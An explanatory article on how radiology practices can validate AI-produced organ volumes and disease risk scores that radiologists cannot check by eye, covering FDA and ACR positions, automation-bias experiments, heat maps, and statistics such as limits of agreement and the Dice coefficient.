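# Validating AI measurements and risk scores that radiologists cannot check by looking at the image

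## Which AI results a radiologist can check and which not

Radiologists are physicians who interpret medical images, such as X-rays, computed tomography (CT) scans and mammograms, and write reports for the doctors who ordered them. Many now work with artificial intelligence (AI) software that analyzes an image and returns a result, which may be a mark on a suspicious spot, an alert that a scan needs attention soon, a volume in millilitres or the probability of a disease. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally regulates such software as a medical device.

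How a radiologist uses an AI result depends on when it arrives. Triage software moves a scan up the reading list before anyone has opened it. Other programs display their result while the radiologist reads the images, or run after the report is finished, as a safety net. In each case the radiologist can accept or override the result, and whatever enters the report does so under the radiologist's name. This assumes that the radiologist can tell a right result from a wrong one, which is doubtful for much of what imaging software now produces.

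### Three kinds of result

A useful way to sort the results is to ask what someone would need to have in hand to prove each one wrong.

When software flags a brain haemorrhage on a head CT scan, a radiologist can check the result by looking at the image. Fresh blood usually looks brighter than the brain around it, so the radiologist can open the flagged slices and look for it. This takes seconds, or a few minutes if the bleed is small. Radiologists make mistakes too, so their agreement with the software doesn't guarantee that the result is correct, but they can see the evidence for and against it. A result that can be checked this way is a visible finding. For visible findings, practices commonly use the radiologist's final report as the reference standard, which is the best available determination of the truth, and compare the software's output against it.

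The volume of a whole organ is a different matter. It is a quantitative output (a number that software computes from an image), and more exactly a measurement, since it describes the patient's present state. Surgeons want to know the volume of a liver before they remove part of it, and the CT scan contains what they need to work it out. A person could do so by tracing the edge of the liver on every slice, adding up the traced areas and multiplying the sum by the distance between slices:

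volume = slice spacing × (area 1 + area 2 + … + area n)

A radiologist can check an AI's measurement of liver volume by outlining the liver on each slice, adding up the areas and multiplying by the slice spacing. Suppose, using invented figures, that the liver appears on 60 slices spaced 0.3 cm apart, with an average area of 85 cm². Its volume is 0.3 × 60 × 85 = 1,530 cm³, or 1,530 ml. At 30 seconds per outline, the tracing takes half an hour per patient, or ten hours for twenty patients. Few practices could spare that time, and a radiologist cannot tell by eye that a reported volume of 1,530 ml should have been 1,650 ml.

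Suppose software reads a mammogram on which no cancer is visible and gives the woman a 3% chance of developing breast cancer within five years. This is a risk score, a quantitative output that gives the probability or category of a future event. A radiologist cannot confirm it by tracing anything on the image. The radiologist may agree that the mammogram shows no cancer, but that is equally compatible with a risk of 1%, 3% or 10%. Checking the score requires later outcomes from a group of women, because a single woman's outcome cannot show whether her risk was 3%.

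People who test risk scores therefore measure two properties in groups of patients, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well a score ranks people who later have the event above those who do not. It is usually summarized by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person with the event scored higher than one without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the share of people who actually have the event. For example, if 1,000 women have a predicted five-year risk of 3%, about 30 should develop cancer in that time. A score can do well on one property and badly on the other. If the software reported half of each woman's true risk, the ranking would not change, but every risk a doctor quoted to a patient would be too low.

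Radiologists can check some numbers by looking at the image. For example, they can repeat an AI measurement of a lung nodule's diameter in a few seconds with an on-screen ruler. A haemorrhage program may attach a probability of 0.93 to its flag, but that probability concerns whether there is blood in the head now, which a radiologist can look for on the scan. Some products report both a measurement and a risk score, such as the amount of coronary calcium and a ten-year risk of heart attack calculated from it. A practice that buys both has to test each one, because good evidence for the calcium measurement does not show that the risk score is accurate.

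### What the FDA asked and what the radiologists answered

The difference between these results became a regulatory matter in autumn 2025, when the FDA asked the public, in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), how they measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in clinical use. The FDA explained that many of these devices are tested mainly retrospectively or against fixed benchmarks, which do not predict how a device will behave in a changing clinic. Drift is a change in a model's inputs, outputs or accuracy after it enters use, and it may occur as patients, equipment and medical practice change.

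The FDA asked six groups of questions: which performance metrics people use and over what period, which methods and infrastructure they rely on, where their data come from, what prompts them to look more closely at a device, how users' habits affect its performance, and what else had helped or hindered them. The agency was most interested in methods already running at scale in clinics. It stated that the request was for discussion only, not draft or final guidance.

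The American College of Radiology (ACR), which represents more than 40,000 physicians, as well as medical physicists, submitted its comments on 1 December 2025. They mostly describe a way to monitor visible findings (ACR, 2025). A practice compares the software's output with the final radiology report, which the ACR calls the primary clinical reference standard, and counts how often the two agree. From the same comparison, it can calculate sensitivity (the share of true cases that the software flags) and positive predictive value (the share of flags that are true). The ACR gives the example of haemorrhage inside the skull, which is dangerous to miss.

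In an invented example, radiologists' reports record haemorrhage in 100 of 1,000 head scans. The software flags 92 of those 100 and another 28 that the reports describe as free of blood. Measured against the reports, its sensitivity is 92% and its positive predictive value is 92 out of 120, or about 77%. The software and the reports disagree on 36 scans, made up of 8 haemorrhages it did not flag and the 28 additional scans it flagged. Experts can reopen those 36 and decide which was right. The ACR recommends that review because an automated determination of the truth can itself be flawed. Reviewing the 36 scans takes about an afternoon and helps the practice assess the software's results on all 1,000, but it will not reveal haemorrhages that both the software and the radiologist missed.

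The same procedure does not work for 1,000 liver volumes, because the reports contain no volumes measured independently of the software. If radiologists have copied the software's figure into the report, the two will agree perfectly, but this is no evidence that the figure is accurate. The procedure also fails for 1,000 five-year cancer risks, because the reports describe only what was visible on the day of the mammogram.

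In its letter answering the FDA's question about barriers, the ACR acknowledged that some software performs a quantitative analysis that the interpreting radiologist cannot easily validate, or could validate only with manual effort that is not feasible in daily practice. It added that risk scores may be confirmable only over time, and only if someone tracks the cases. The ACR judged that current infrastructure and approaches cannot easily solve either problem. As a modest remedy, it said that following a program's performance over time on the same use can provide insights and aid future monitoring.

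This passage is a professional body's judgement rather than a measurement, since the ACR gave no count of the products affected and no timings. But the ACR was arguing against its own interest, so it had little reason to exaggerate what its registry cannot do. It runs Assess-AI, a national registry through which practices monitor their software, and in the same letter it asked the FDA to recognise participation in such registries as helping manufacturers to meet their monitoring commitments after sale.

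The ACR's Assess-AI registry uses a large language model to extract labels from radiology reports, then measures how often the clinical software agrees with those labels (ACR, 2026). The ACR lists twelve uses that the registry supports, including haemorrhage, collapsed lung, neck fracture and misplaced tubes. Two of the twelve, bone age and breast density, are closer to measurements, but radiologists routinely assess both by looking at the image, so their reports can contain an opinion to compare with the software's result. The list does not include whole-organ volume or the risk of a future disease.

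Some results also take years to check. When the FDA asked over what period people judge real-world performance, the ACR described a three-phase review that some institutions complete in about three to six months: a trial on cases with known truth, a limited trial on current patients, and then full use with continued monitoring. That is ample time to check haemorrhage software, but if a woman receives a five-year risk score in the first week, about four and a half years of the predicted period will remain when the review ends.

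The ACR is trying to widen what counts as a reference standard. It told the FDA that it plans to connect to local electronic health records. Tessa Cook, who chaired the committee that wrote the ACR's practice parameter on AI, said in AuntMinnie's *SIIM* (2026) that work to improve reference standards through such integration was under way. This should help with risk scores, because a cancer diagnosis eventually appears in a health record. It seems likely to do less for organ volumes, which appear in few records, and only when a person or a program has already measured them.

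### What the FDA has done since

No FDA reply to the comments on this request was known by autumn 2026. The agency's actions on related questions give some idea of its thinking.

In a letter of 1 April 2026, the FDA refused a petition to exempt certain radiology software for detection, diagnosis and triage from premarket notification, in which a company submits evidence to the FDA before it sells a device. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, the FDA cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limitations of monitoring after sale, and it would not accept monitoring plans run by manufacturers as a substitute for premarket review. Much of this software produces results that a radiologist can look for on the image. If the FDA finds monitoring inadequate to replace premarket review for such software, it has even less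 reason to rely on monitoring for numbers that nobody can check at the workstation.

On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on generative AI (software that produces new text or images) in medical devices and asked for comments by 19 October. The paper covers monitoring after sale, with effort in proportion to risk. Like the 2025 request, it drew on a November 2024 meeting of the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee. The ACR has pointed out that the paper is not a policy proposal, guidance or rule. The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs. A program that outlines a liver or scores a mammogram need not be generative, so any resulting policy may not cover it.

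The closest thing to forthcoming rules is draft guidance that the FDA published in January 2025, before the request, on marketing submissions for AI-enabled devices and on managing the devices throughout their use. MedTech Dive reported that the final version was on the agency's lower-priority list for fiscal 2026, to be finished if resources allowed. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that it is now among the FDA's top priorities for fiscal 2027, together with a draft on generative AI. Until the final guidance appears, a practice that wants to know how to monitor a volume or a risk score has no FDA answer to the problem that the ACR described.

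### The user who can judge validity

In early May 2026, the ACR's Council approved a practice parameter, or statement of good practice, for imaging AI, prepared jointly with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM, 2026). The ACR describes its parameters as educational tools rather than inflexible rules, and cautions against using them in court as a legal standard of care.

The copy of the parameter on the ACR's server defines a qualified end-user of an imaging AI model as a licensed practitioner who can interpret medical images without the model's help and has been trained to use the model, including how to assess whether its output is valid. A later passage advises that only users who can "accurately assess the veracity of the model output" should use the technology. This copy has no adoption date and has blanks where the committee members' names should be, so the adopted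 wording may differ in places.

Both conditions make sense for a haemorrhage flag, and any radiologist who reads head scans can meet them. For a liver volume, the radiologist can interpret the scan unaided but has no practicable way of knowing whether 1,530 millilitres is right. For a five-year cancer risk, even the requirement to interpret images independently makes less sense, since reading a mammogram for cancer is a different skill from forecasting who will develop it. The parameter's scope expressly includes AI that quantifies lesions and organ sizes, so the ACR and SIIM cannot have overlooked measuring software. Read literally, the text covers these programs but leaves almost nobody qualified to use them. Only five months before the vote, the ACR had told the FDA that the interpreting radiologist cannot simply validate some of their results.

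The ACR's December letter recommended that training emphasise reviewing and validating outputs with professional judgement, but a few paragraphs later it explained why that is sometimes impossible. This may be because the idea of the qualified user was developed with detection software in mind. When the ACR commented on the petition that the FDA later refused, it described qualified end users as people trained to interpret images without the device. For software that marks things on an image, having that training is nearly the same as being able to check the result.

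The parameter can be read more loosely, so that a user assesses validity by knowing how the model performed in tests on patients like this one, on which scanners it fails, and whether the case falls within its intended use. This is probably the only reading under which a practice could use a volume or a risk score at all, and other parts of the text support it. The parameter also says that users should understand a model's capabilities and limitations, and how image quality and patient characteristics affect it. It says that each practice should have local experts test a model on local data, against criteria agreed beforehand, and should monitor the model afterwards.

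The radiologist at the workstation can no longer validate the number case by case, so the practice has to validate it on groups of patients before relying on it, and keep that validation up to date. The parameter does not specify what to measure when validating an organ volume or a five-year risk. The metrics in the ACR's letter include AUC but not calibration or any measure of how far a volume may be from the true value. The text nevertheless assigns responsibility and liability for the resulting care to practices and their physicians.

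The evidence a practice needs therefore depends on the kind of result. The times below are rough illustrations, and the half-hour for a liver comes from the invented figures above.

| Kind of result | What would confirm it | Who could do so | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible finding, such as a flagged brain haemorrhage | Looking at the flagged images, with expert review where software and report disagree | The radiologist who reads the scan | Seconds to a few minutes |
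| Measurement too laborious to repeat, such as the volume of a whole liver | Tracing the organ by hand on every slice and comparing the volumes | A radiologist or another trained reader with time set aside, for a sample of patients | About half an hour per patient |
| Risk score, such as five-year breast cancer risk | Comparing predicted risks with the cancers that occur in a large group of women | Nobody on the day of the scan; later, a team that can link the scores to diagnoses in health records | Five years from the scan, or less if the practice scores old mammograms whose outcomes it already knows |

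## What can be checked in a single case, and what that leaves unproved

A practice has to validate an AI measurement or risk score on groups of patients, but a radiologist can still check some things about a single result in a minute or two. In two invented examples, a man awaiting surgery has a reported liver volume of 1,530 ml, and a woman with a normal mammogram has a reported five-year breast cancer risk of 3%.

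### Six checks on one patient's result

The radiologist can first confirm that the result belongs to this patient and this examination. In its letter to the FDA, the ACR said that practices should watch for misrouted data, examination codes that do not map to the right model, and scans that reach the software incomplete or late. It expects such failures to recur because scanners, protocols and examination names keep changing. Comparing the name, date and image series catches a volume from another patient or from last year's scan, but not a mistake the software makes on the right images.

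The manufacturer's instructions for use list the scanners and image types that the software supports. The list matters because a model can depend on features of the equipment. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli, Bagci and colleagues, 2026) describes mammography models that picked up characteristics of one manufacturer's images and performed worse on other equipment. Checking the list can show that a scanner is unsupported, but not that a setting has changed on a supported one or that the software is accurate on the scanners listed.

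Radiologists can also check image quality. They will notice if the man breathed during the scan, if metal has streaked the images, or if the top of the liver is missing. But they judge quality by whether they can read the image, and software may be sensitive to differences in noise or processing that they cannot see. Some programs therefore estimate their own uncertainty, for example by running several separately trained models on the same image and comparing the results. Widely different results suggest an unfamiliar kind of image, but similar results are weaker evidence that the software is right, since the models may share the same error. Durak and colleagues also caution that software cannot determine whether its uncertainty estimates still hold in a new clinical setting.

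For the liver, the radiologist can also inspect the software's outline. Scrolling through the slices takes far less time than tracing them, and it shows whether the outline includes the stomach or leaves out the left lobe. Small errors are harder to see. The liver in the earlier example has an average area of 85 cm² per slice. If each cross-section were a circle, its radius would be about 5.2 cm. An outline drawn 2 mm too far out all the way round would enclose about 91.6 cm², and the measured volume would rise from 1,530 ml to about 1,650 ml. On a typical abdominal CT scan, 2 mm is only two or three pixels, and the radiologist would have to notice it while scrolling through 60 slices.

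A correct outline also doesn't show that the arithmetic is right. If the slices are 0.25 cm apart but the software multiplies by 0.3, it will report 1,530 ml for a liver of 1,275 ml, even if the outline is perfect on every slice. If the software displays the spacing it used, the radiologist can catch this error by comparing that figure with the spacing recorded in the scan.

Comparing a measurement with the possible range catches gross errors, such as a liver volume of 153 ml or 15,300 ml, which may come from a misplaced decimal point. It can't show whether 1,530 ml or 1,650 ml is correct, because both are ordinary volumes for an adult. It is even less useful for the woman's score, since 1%, 3% and 6% are all believable risks.

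Finally, the radiologist can compare the result with earlier examinations. If the man's liver measured 1,500 ml two months ago, a new value of 2,300 ml would be a reason to recheck the images. A small difference may not be a real change, because every method has limited repeatability (how closely results agree when the same patient is measured again under the same conditions). Results can also agree and still be wrong. If the outline is 2 mm too wide on both scans, the two volumes will match, but both will be too high.

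The woman's result can pass every check that applies to it. The mammogram is hers, the machine is on the list, the images are good, and her score of 3% is a possible value and close to last year's 2.8%. Her true risk could still be 1.5% or 6%, and the score comes with no outline for the radiologist to inspect.

### Why an outline supports a volume and a heat map does not support a risk

The liver's volume is calculated from its outline, which the radiologist can check because the edge of the liver is visible on the scan. If the outline and the slice spacing are right, the volume has to be right too.

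A five-year risk has no edge to draw. What some programs display instead is a heat map, also called a saliency map, which colours the parts of the image that contributed most to the output. One of the most common methods is Grad-CAM. It works on a late layer of the neural network, where the image has become a stack of coarse grids, each recording how strongly some learned pattern appears at each position. Grad-CAM gives each grid a weight, which is the average amount by which the output would change if the values in that grid changed slightly. It then adds the grids together and keeps the positive values:

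heat map = positive part of (weight 1 × grid 1 + weight 2 × grid 2 + … + weight n × grid n)

Suppose a developer adds a faulty final step that doubles every risk, so that the woman's 3% becomes 6%. The output now responds twice as strongly to every grid, so every weight and every value on the map doubles. Most displays stretch the colours between the map's lowest and highest values, so the picture would be identical. The radiologist would see the same highlighted patch of breast tissue whether the reported risk was 3% or 6%, and could not tell from the patch which figure was right.

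The map may not even reflect what the model learned. Durak and colleagues call an explanation plausible if it matches what a clinician expects and faithful if it reflects the computation the model performed. Looking at the map tests only plausibility. They cite an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues progressively replaced a model's learned values with random ones. Several popular methods kept producing similar maps, apparently because the maps followed edges and textures in the image.

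Heat maps also highlight the wrong place fairly often when the finding is visible. In a mammography test that Durak and colleagues report, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the expert-marked lesion in 41% of cases. For two related methods, the figures were 30% and 35%. Researchers seldom measure the quality of such explanations. Of 490 radiology studies of deep learning published between 2016 and early 2021, 179 included some form of explanation, and only one of those used a formal measure of its quality.

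A heat map can still expose a bad model. Some models for detecting a collapsed lung relied on the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it, and a bright patch over the drain would reveal this. For this reason, Durak and colleagues consider such maps valuable for auditing software. The method works less well for a five-year risk, because nobody knows which parts of a normal mammogram an accurate model should rely on. A bright patch over a text label would be alarming, but a radiologist can learn very little from one over breast tissue. The radiologist may also be tempted to search that tissue for a cancer, although the FDA's condition for such a score is that it should not guide how anyone reads the images.

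### What a severity score means

Many products give a severity score for a disease that may already be present, such as a 6 for suspicion of breast cancer. Unlike with a five-year risk, the radiologist can look for the disease on the image, but the number itself is still hard to check. *Is a score enough?* (Bernstein, van Assen and colleagues, 2025) argues that radiologists often do not know what the number means. This commentary draws on psychology and statistics to describe six problems, but it does not measure how often each occurs.

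Mammography programs use different scales. One scores from 1 to 10, while another gives a percentage, and each company builds its scale from its own data by methods that are often secret. A radiologist may use several scales in a day. A product's scale can also change. In a hypothetical case from the paper, a company updates its software after a year, and an image that used to score 3 now scores 2. This limits comparison with earlier examinations, because a lower score may reflect the update.

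Radiologists may also interpret the same score differently. One may think a score of 2 justifies a biopsy while another waits for a 3, and the same radiologist's threshold may shift with experience. Few know how scores are distributed among their own patients, so they cannot tell whether a 3 is unusual. Red and green displays can also mislead, because the colours do not mean the same thing in every culture and about 8% of men of European descent have trouble telling them apart. Bernstein and colleagues expect radiologists who have no guidance on what a score means to be prone to anchoring, in which a first number pulls later judgements towards it, and to automation bias, in which people trust a machine's output too much.

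One proposal is for software to display two error rates next to each score. To calculate these rates, a radiology practice would run the software on its own past examinations and treat each possible score as a cut-off. The false discovery rate is the share of examinations at or above the cut-off in which the disease is absent, and the false omission rate is the share of those below it in which the disease is present. In the proposal's example, a cut-off of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 has a false discovery rate of 98% and a false omission rate of 0.24%.

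Invented counts show how those rates could arise. Of 10,000 old mammograms, 2,500 score 0.2 or higher, and 50 of those women have cancer. The other 2,450, or 98%, do not. Among the 7,500 women who score lower, 18 have cancer, or 0.24%. A radiologist who took a score of 0.2 to mean a 20% chance of cancer would greatly overestimate the risk, because only 2% of the women at or above that score have it.

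The two rates are more useful than a bare score, but each is an average over everyone on one side of the cut-off. The 2% covers women who scored 0.2 and women who scored 0.9, so the figure for a woman at exactly 0.2 is probably lower. Bernstein and colleagues hypothesize that the rates would help radiologists, and suggest testing this by having them read the same cases twice, about 30 days apart, once with the rates and once without.

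### What happens when the AI is wrong

Several experiments have given radiologists wrong AI results to see whether they would notice. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, came closest to testing a bare percentage. They gave 15 fictional breast cases to 20 radiology residents, doctors training in the specialty. Each case described the findings in writing, then gave the AI's estimated risk of malignancy with a short interpretation. Each case had two versions, one with a suitable estimate and one with a wrong estimate, and each resident saw only one of them. The wrong estimates differed from the suitable ones by 33 to 80 percentage points.

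The ten junior residents recommended the right management in 77.3% of cases with a suitable estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one. For malignant cases, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. The ten senior residents, who had all completed a breast imaging rotation, scored 90.7% with suitable estimates and 89.3% with wrong ones. The samples were small, with 25 answers for each malignant-case percentage. The study also had no condition without AI, so the gap may partly reflect help from the suitable estimates as well as harm from the wrong ones.

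Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, used real images and a commercial AI product. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the vessel wall) in 20 magnetic resonance scans of the brain's arteries. They read each scan with and without the AI, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the AI had marked at least one harmless structure as an aneurysm. The three least experienced readers rated these structures as certainly normal 63.3% of the time without the AI and 23.3% of the time with it, and their recommendations for a follow-up MRI rose from 9 to 21. The three most experienced readers gave the normal rating 63.3% of the time with or without the AI. The least experienced readers also found 69% of the true aneurysms without the AI and all of them with it.

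Experience protected readers less in an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion in breast imaging. Beside each mammogram was a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

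Wrong answers were much more common in these experiments than a practice would accept from a product, so the figures do not predict error rates in a clinic. The overall effect there could be smaller because readers would see fewer wrong results. But each wrong result could have a larger effect, because clinicians may become less vigilant when a system rarely errs, according to the AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality.

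In all three experiments, the readers had some means of catching the error. The senior residents' median confidence was 5 out of 5 in the suitable estimates and 1 in the wrong ones, presumably because the written findings contradicted those numbers. A normal mammogram shows nothing that would contradict a wrong five-year risk score. None of these experiments tested such a score, but experience would probably protect readers less when they have no evidence to check it against.

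A common remedy is for radiologists to form their own opinion before they see the AI's. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Michael Bernstein, who led the commentary on severity scores, recommends considering this even though it takes longer. It suits haemorrhages and nodules, but it helps little with a five-year risk, which radiologists can't estimate independently. For a liver volume, they would have to trace the liver.

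### What the radiologist's signature can vouch for

The radiologist still signs the report. The ACR and the Radiological Society of North America (2020) told the FDA that responsibility for a patient's imaging care "rests solely with the interpreting physician". No radiology AI that worked without a physician was on the market at the time. In a February letter to the US health department, the ACR (2026) gave a reason for relying on the physician. It wrote that detection and diagnosis software typically performs well when users could do the same task without it, because they can then help limit the risks.

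There is a good argument for this view when the radiologist and the software can look for the same thing. In an example from Knowable Magazine, the radiologist Curtis Langlotz imagines software that detects 95% of lung nodules and radiologists who detect 90%. The radiologists would still find some of the 5% that the software missed. If the misses were unrelated, both would miss only 0.5% of nodules, though a faint nodule is probably hard for both to detect. The gain depends on the radiologist having a separate way to reach the answer, and radiologists have no such way to reach a five-year risk.

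Critics of relying on clinicians say that requiring a clinician's signature can determine who is blamed for errors without preventing them. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who sees a harmless thyroid cyst where the AI reports a probable cancer. Accepting the result may lead to needless treatment, while overriding it exposes the doctor to liability if the AI is right. Two of the radiologists in Kim and colleagues' experiment also said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding they doubted. Duke Health's *Comment* lists four conditions for meaningful oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. A radiologist doesn't have time to check a liver volume, and more time would not help them check a five-year risk.

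The alternative is to treat the number like a laboratory result. A doctor trusts a blood potassium value without repeating the test by hand because the laboratory validated the method and keeps checking it. *Who's Running QC on Artificial Intelligence?* (Raymond, 2026) describes these checks. Before a new analyser reports on any patient, the laboratory establishes its accuracy, precision and reliable range, and runs it in parallel with existing methods. Each morning, staff test control samples before the first patient's sample. They also take part in proficiency testing, in which an outside body checks the laboratory's results, and they revalidate when a batch of chemicals changes. If the analyser stops working properly, they take it out of service.

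In the United States, the rules known as CLIA legally require laboratories to validate tests before use and to continue quality control afterward, according to ADLM, the professional association for laboratory medicine. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that the pathologist Daniel Herman and two colleagues have proposed a similar system for AI. Herman says CLIA works because each laboratory has a director who is accountable for the results. He also argues that an individual clinician cannot be expected to catch every way an AI tool can go wrong.

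Supporters of human review can point out that quality control tests the instrument, not the patient's examination. Even a perfectly validated program will report a wrong volume if it receives another patient's scan or one that cuts off the top of the liver, and only someone who looks at the case will notice. Laboratories have the same problem, and they reject mislabelled or spoiled samples before testing them. In a laboratory-style system, radiologists could do that job by checking identity, image quality and outline.

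A harder objection is that risk scores have no equivalent of a laboratory's control samples. A laboratory can buy a sample with a known potassium concentration, and a radiology practice can make something comparable for liver volumes by having experts trace a set of scans. But the practice has no mammogram with a known risk of 3%, because one woman's outcome cannot reveal her risk. Re-running an old mammogram each morning would show whether the software still gives the same answer, but not whether that answer was right. Repeating a doubtful test also helps less than it does in a laboratory, because a second blood sample gives some new evidence, while the same software run again on the same image will usually return the same number. Pathologists find it difficult to validate algorithms too. One told CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, that it is "not entirely obvious what the relevant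 comparison is", and another said that CLIA does not specify a protocol.

The laboratory model therefore fits the liver volume better than the cancer risk, but it gives a more convincing reason to trust either number than human review does. Human review works best as a narrower task within that model. The legal scholar Nicholson Price recommends something similar in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). He wants regulators and hospitals to give clinicians clear, limited roles for now, and in the longer term to evaluate AI as an independent tool that does not depend on constant supervision. For the man's liver, the radiologist would confirm that the scan is his, that its quality is adequate and that the outline is correct, and a named person in the practice would be responsible for the accuracy of the volumes. For the woman's score, the radiologist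 could vouch only for the mammogram.

Radiologists have a legal reason to want that second person's figures. Bernstein told AJMC that in his group's experiments, people who knew the AI's error rate were more sympathetic to a radiologist who had wrongly disagreed with it. A practice can estimate an error rate for liver volumes within weeks by tracing the liver on a sample of scans.

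## Validating measurements that are too laborious to repeat by hand

If a practice scans 40 patients a day and outlining an organ by hand takes 30 minutes per patient, the tracing would take 20 hours a day. Half an hour is realistic, because Kuss, Ulbricht and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison between automated and manual segmentation in computed tomography*, needed 25 to 30 minutes per patient to outline muscle and fat by hand on only one slice from each CT scan. Their software took about five minutes.

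The practice can instead trace the livers of a sample of patients by hand. Tracing sixty livers takes about 30 hours, which two radiologists could spread over a few months, and the results indicate how far the software's volumes are likely to be from the truth in later patients. The practice first chooses a reference standard. It then estimates the software's average error and how much individual errors vary around that average, and measures how much the volume varies when nothing in the patient has changed. Once the software is in use, the practice audits random samples.

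Before collecting any data, the practice should write down how large an error it will accept. The FDA's *Technical Performance Assessment of Quantitative Imaging in Radiological Device Premarket Submissions* (2022), which is non-binding guidance, recommends that manufacturers do the same. The acceptable error depends on how the measurement will be used. An error of 100 ml hardly matters when a doctor is checking whether a liver is enlarged, but it is serious when a surgeon plans to leave 400 ml of liver behind.

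### Choosing a reference standard

For organ volumes, the usual reference standard is a set of outlines that experts draw by hand. The experts should draw these without seeing the software's outlines. Correcting the software's outline is much quicker, but an expert who does so will probably leave a 2 mm error in place, making the software appear more accurate than it is.

A second option is to scan a phantom, an object of known size, as if it were a patient. The FDA's guidance calls phantoms a high-quality reference standard because the true value is known, but warns that they are simplifications. Scanning a plastic liver of exactly 1,500 ml would show if the software multiplies by the wrong slice spacing. It would not show whether the software separates the liver from the stomach correctly, because the phantom has no stomach, or how breathing affects the measurement.

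Some quantities, such as the pressure inside an artery, have no visible edge to trace. The reference standard for these may have to be an invasive measurement, which researchers can collect only from patients who needed the procedure anyway.

### Average error and limits of agreement

Suppose a radiologist traces ten livers, and the software's volumes differ from the tracings by +20, +60, −10, +45, +30, +80, −20, +35, +10 and +50 ml. These figures are invented. The average difference is the bias:

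bias = sum of the differences ÷ number of patients = 300 ÷ 10 = 30 ml

The software therefore reads 30 ml high on average. To find out how wrong it may be in one patient, the practice also needs the standard deviation of the differences, a measure of how widely they scatter around their average. Here it is 31 ml. The limits of agreement, which the statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman made popular, combine the two:

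limits of agreement = bias ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

This gives limits of 30 ± 61 ml, or −31 to +91 ml. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 95% of patients will have a difference between those limits. A Bland-Altman plot shows each patient as a point, with the difference between the two methods plotted against their average. It can reveal whether errors grow with organ size, as they often do, in which case a single pair of limits is too wide for small livers and too narrow for large ones.

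With ten patients, the upper limit of 91 ml is uncertain by nearly 40 ml in either direction, so the true limit could be about 130 ml. If the practice had decided to accept errors of up to 120 ml, ten patients would be too few to show that the limit was acceptable. With 100 patients, the uncertainty would shrink to about 11 ml.

Many studies emphasise correlation instead, which can be misleading. The correlation coefficient, r, describes how closely the points lie to a straight line, and it is 1 whenever they all lie on a rising line, whatever its slope. Software that reported 80% of every true volume would have an r of 1 but would report a 1,530 ml liver as 1,224 ml.

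Kuss and colleagues compared software with manual outlines in 126 patients at one Brazilian centre, using a slice at the third lumbar vertebra, where doctors commonly assess muscle loss. The correlation for muscle area was 0.98, but the software underestimated it by 12.8 cm² on average, with limits of agreement from −60 to +35 cm². Adults commonly have 100 to 200 cm² of muscle at this level, so the software could report a patient with 130 cm² as having 70. Errors this large alongside such a high correlation probably mean that the error changes with the amount of muscle.

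For the fat around the abdominal organs, the bias was only −0.35 cm², but the limits of agreement were about −60 and +59 cm². The measurements are therefore usable for estimating the average of a large population, but not for assessing one patient. Kuss and colleagues consider the agreement for muscle satisfactory, which is hard to accept for individual care. Students built the software for research and no regulator has approved it, so the results do not describe commercial products.

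### Why a high overlap score can hide a wrong volume

Developers often report how well two outlines overlap rather than how well two volumes agree. The most common measure is the Dice coefficient, which *A Comprehensive Survey of Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) defines for a software outline and an expert outline as:

Dice = 2 × area inside both outlines ÷ (area of one outline + area of the other)

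Dice runs from 0, when the outlines do not overlap, to 1, when they are identical. In the earlier liver example, the software's outline was 2 mm too far out and enclosed 91.6 cm² per slice instead of 85. It contained the whole liver, so the overlap is 85 cm² and Dice is 2 × 85 ÷ (85 + 91.6), or 0.96. Most readers would call that excellent, but the software would report a liver volume of about 1,650 ml instead of 1,530 ml, and it would make a similar error in every patient.

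Suppose another program includes 3 cm² of stomach on each slice and leaves out 3 cm² of the liver's left lobe. The two outlines overlap by 82 cm², so Dice is 2 × 82 ÷ (85 + 85), which is also 0.96. This program reports the right volume because its two mistakes cancel. Dice measures only the amount of mismatch, so it doesn't show whether the mismatches add up or cancel out when the volume is calculated.

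The score also depends on the size of the structure. If the software drew the same 2 mm margin around a tumour 2 cm across, its outline would enclose 44% more area than the tumour, and Dice would fall to 0.82. This makes it difficult to compare groups of patients. *Sex-based Bias Inherent in the Dice Similarity Coefficient* (2025) discusses scores of 0.89 for men and 0.87 for women, which might mean that a model works less well for women or only that their organs are smaller. To isolate the effect of size, the researchers added or removed a fixed margin around each organ instead of using a model's outlines, so any difference in the scores had to come from the patients' anatomy.

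The pattern also appears with real software. *Independent validation of the Mosamatic deep learning automated skeletal muscle and adipose* tested a body-composition tool on 604 CT images from Chinese cancer patients. The median Dice score was between 0.97 and 0.98 for muscle and two kinds of fat, but scores tended to be lower in patients who had little of the tissue, who are often the patients a doctor is worried about.

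A practice that plans to use a volume measurement should ask the manufacturer for its bias and limits of agreement in millilitres. Dice is still useful for finding where an outline goes wrong.

### How good are the experts?

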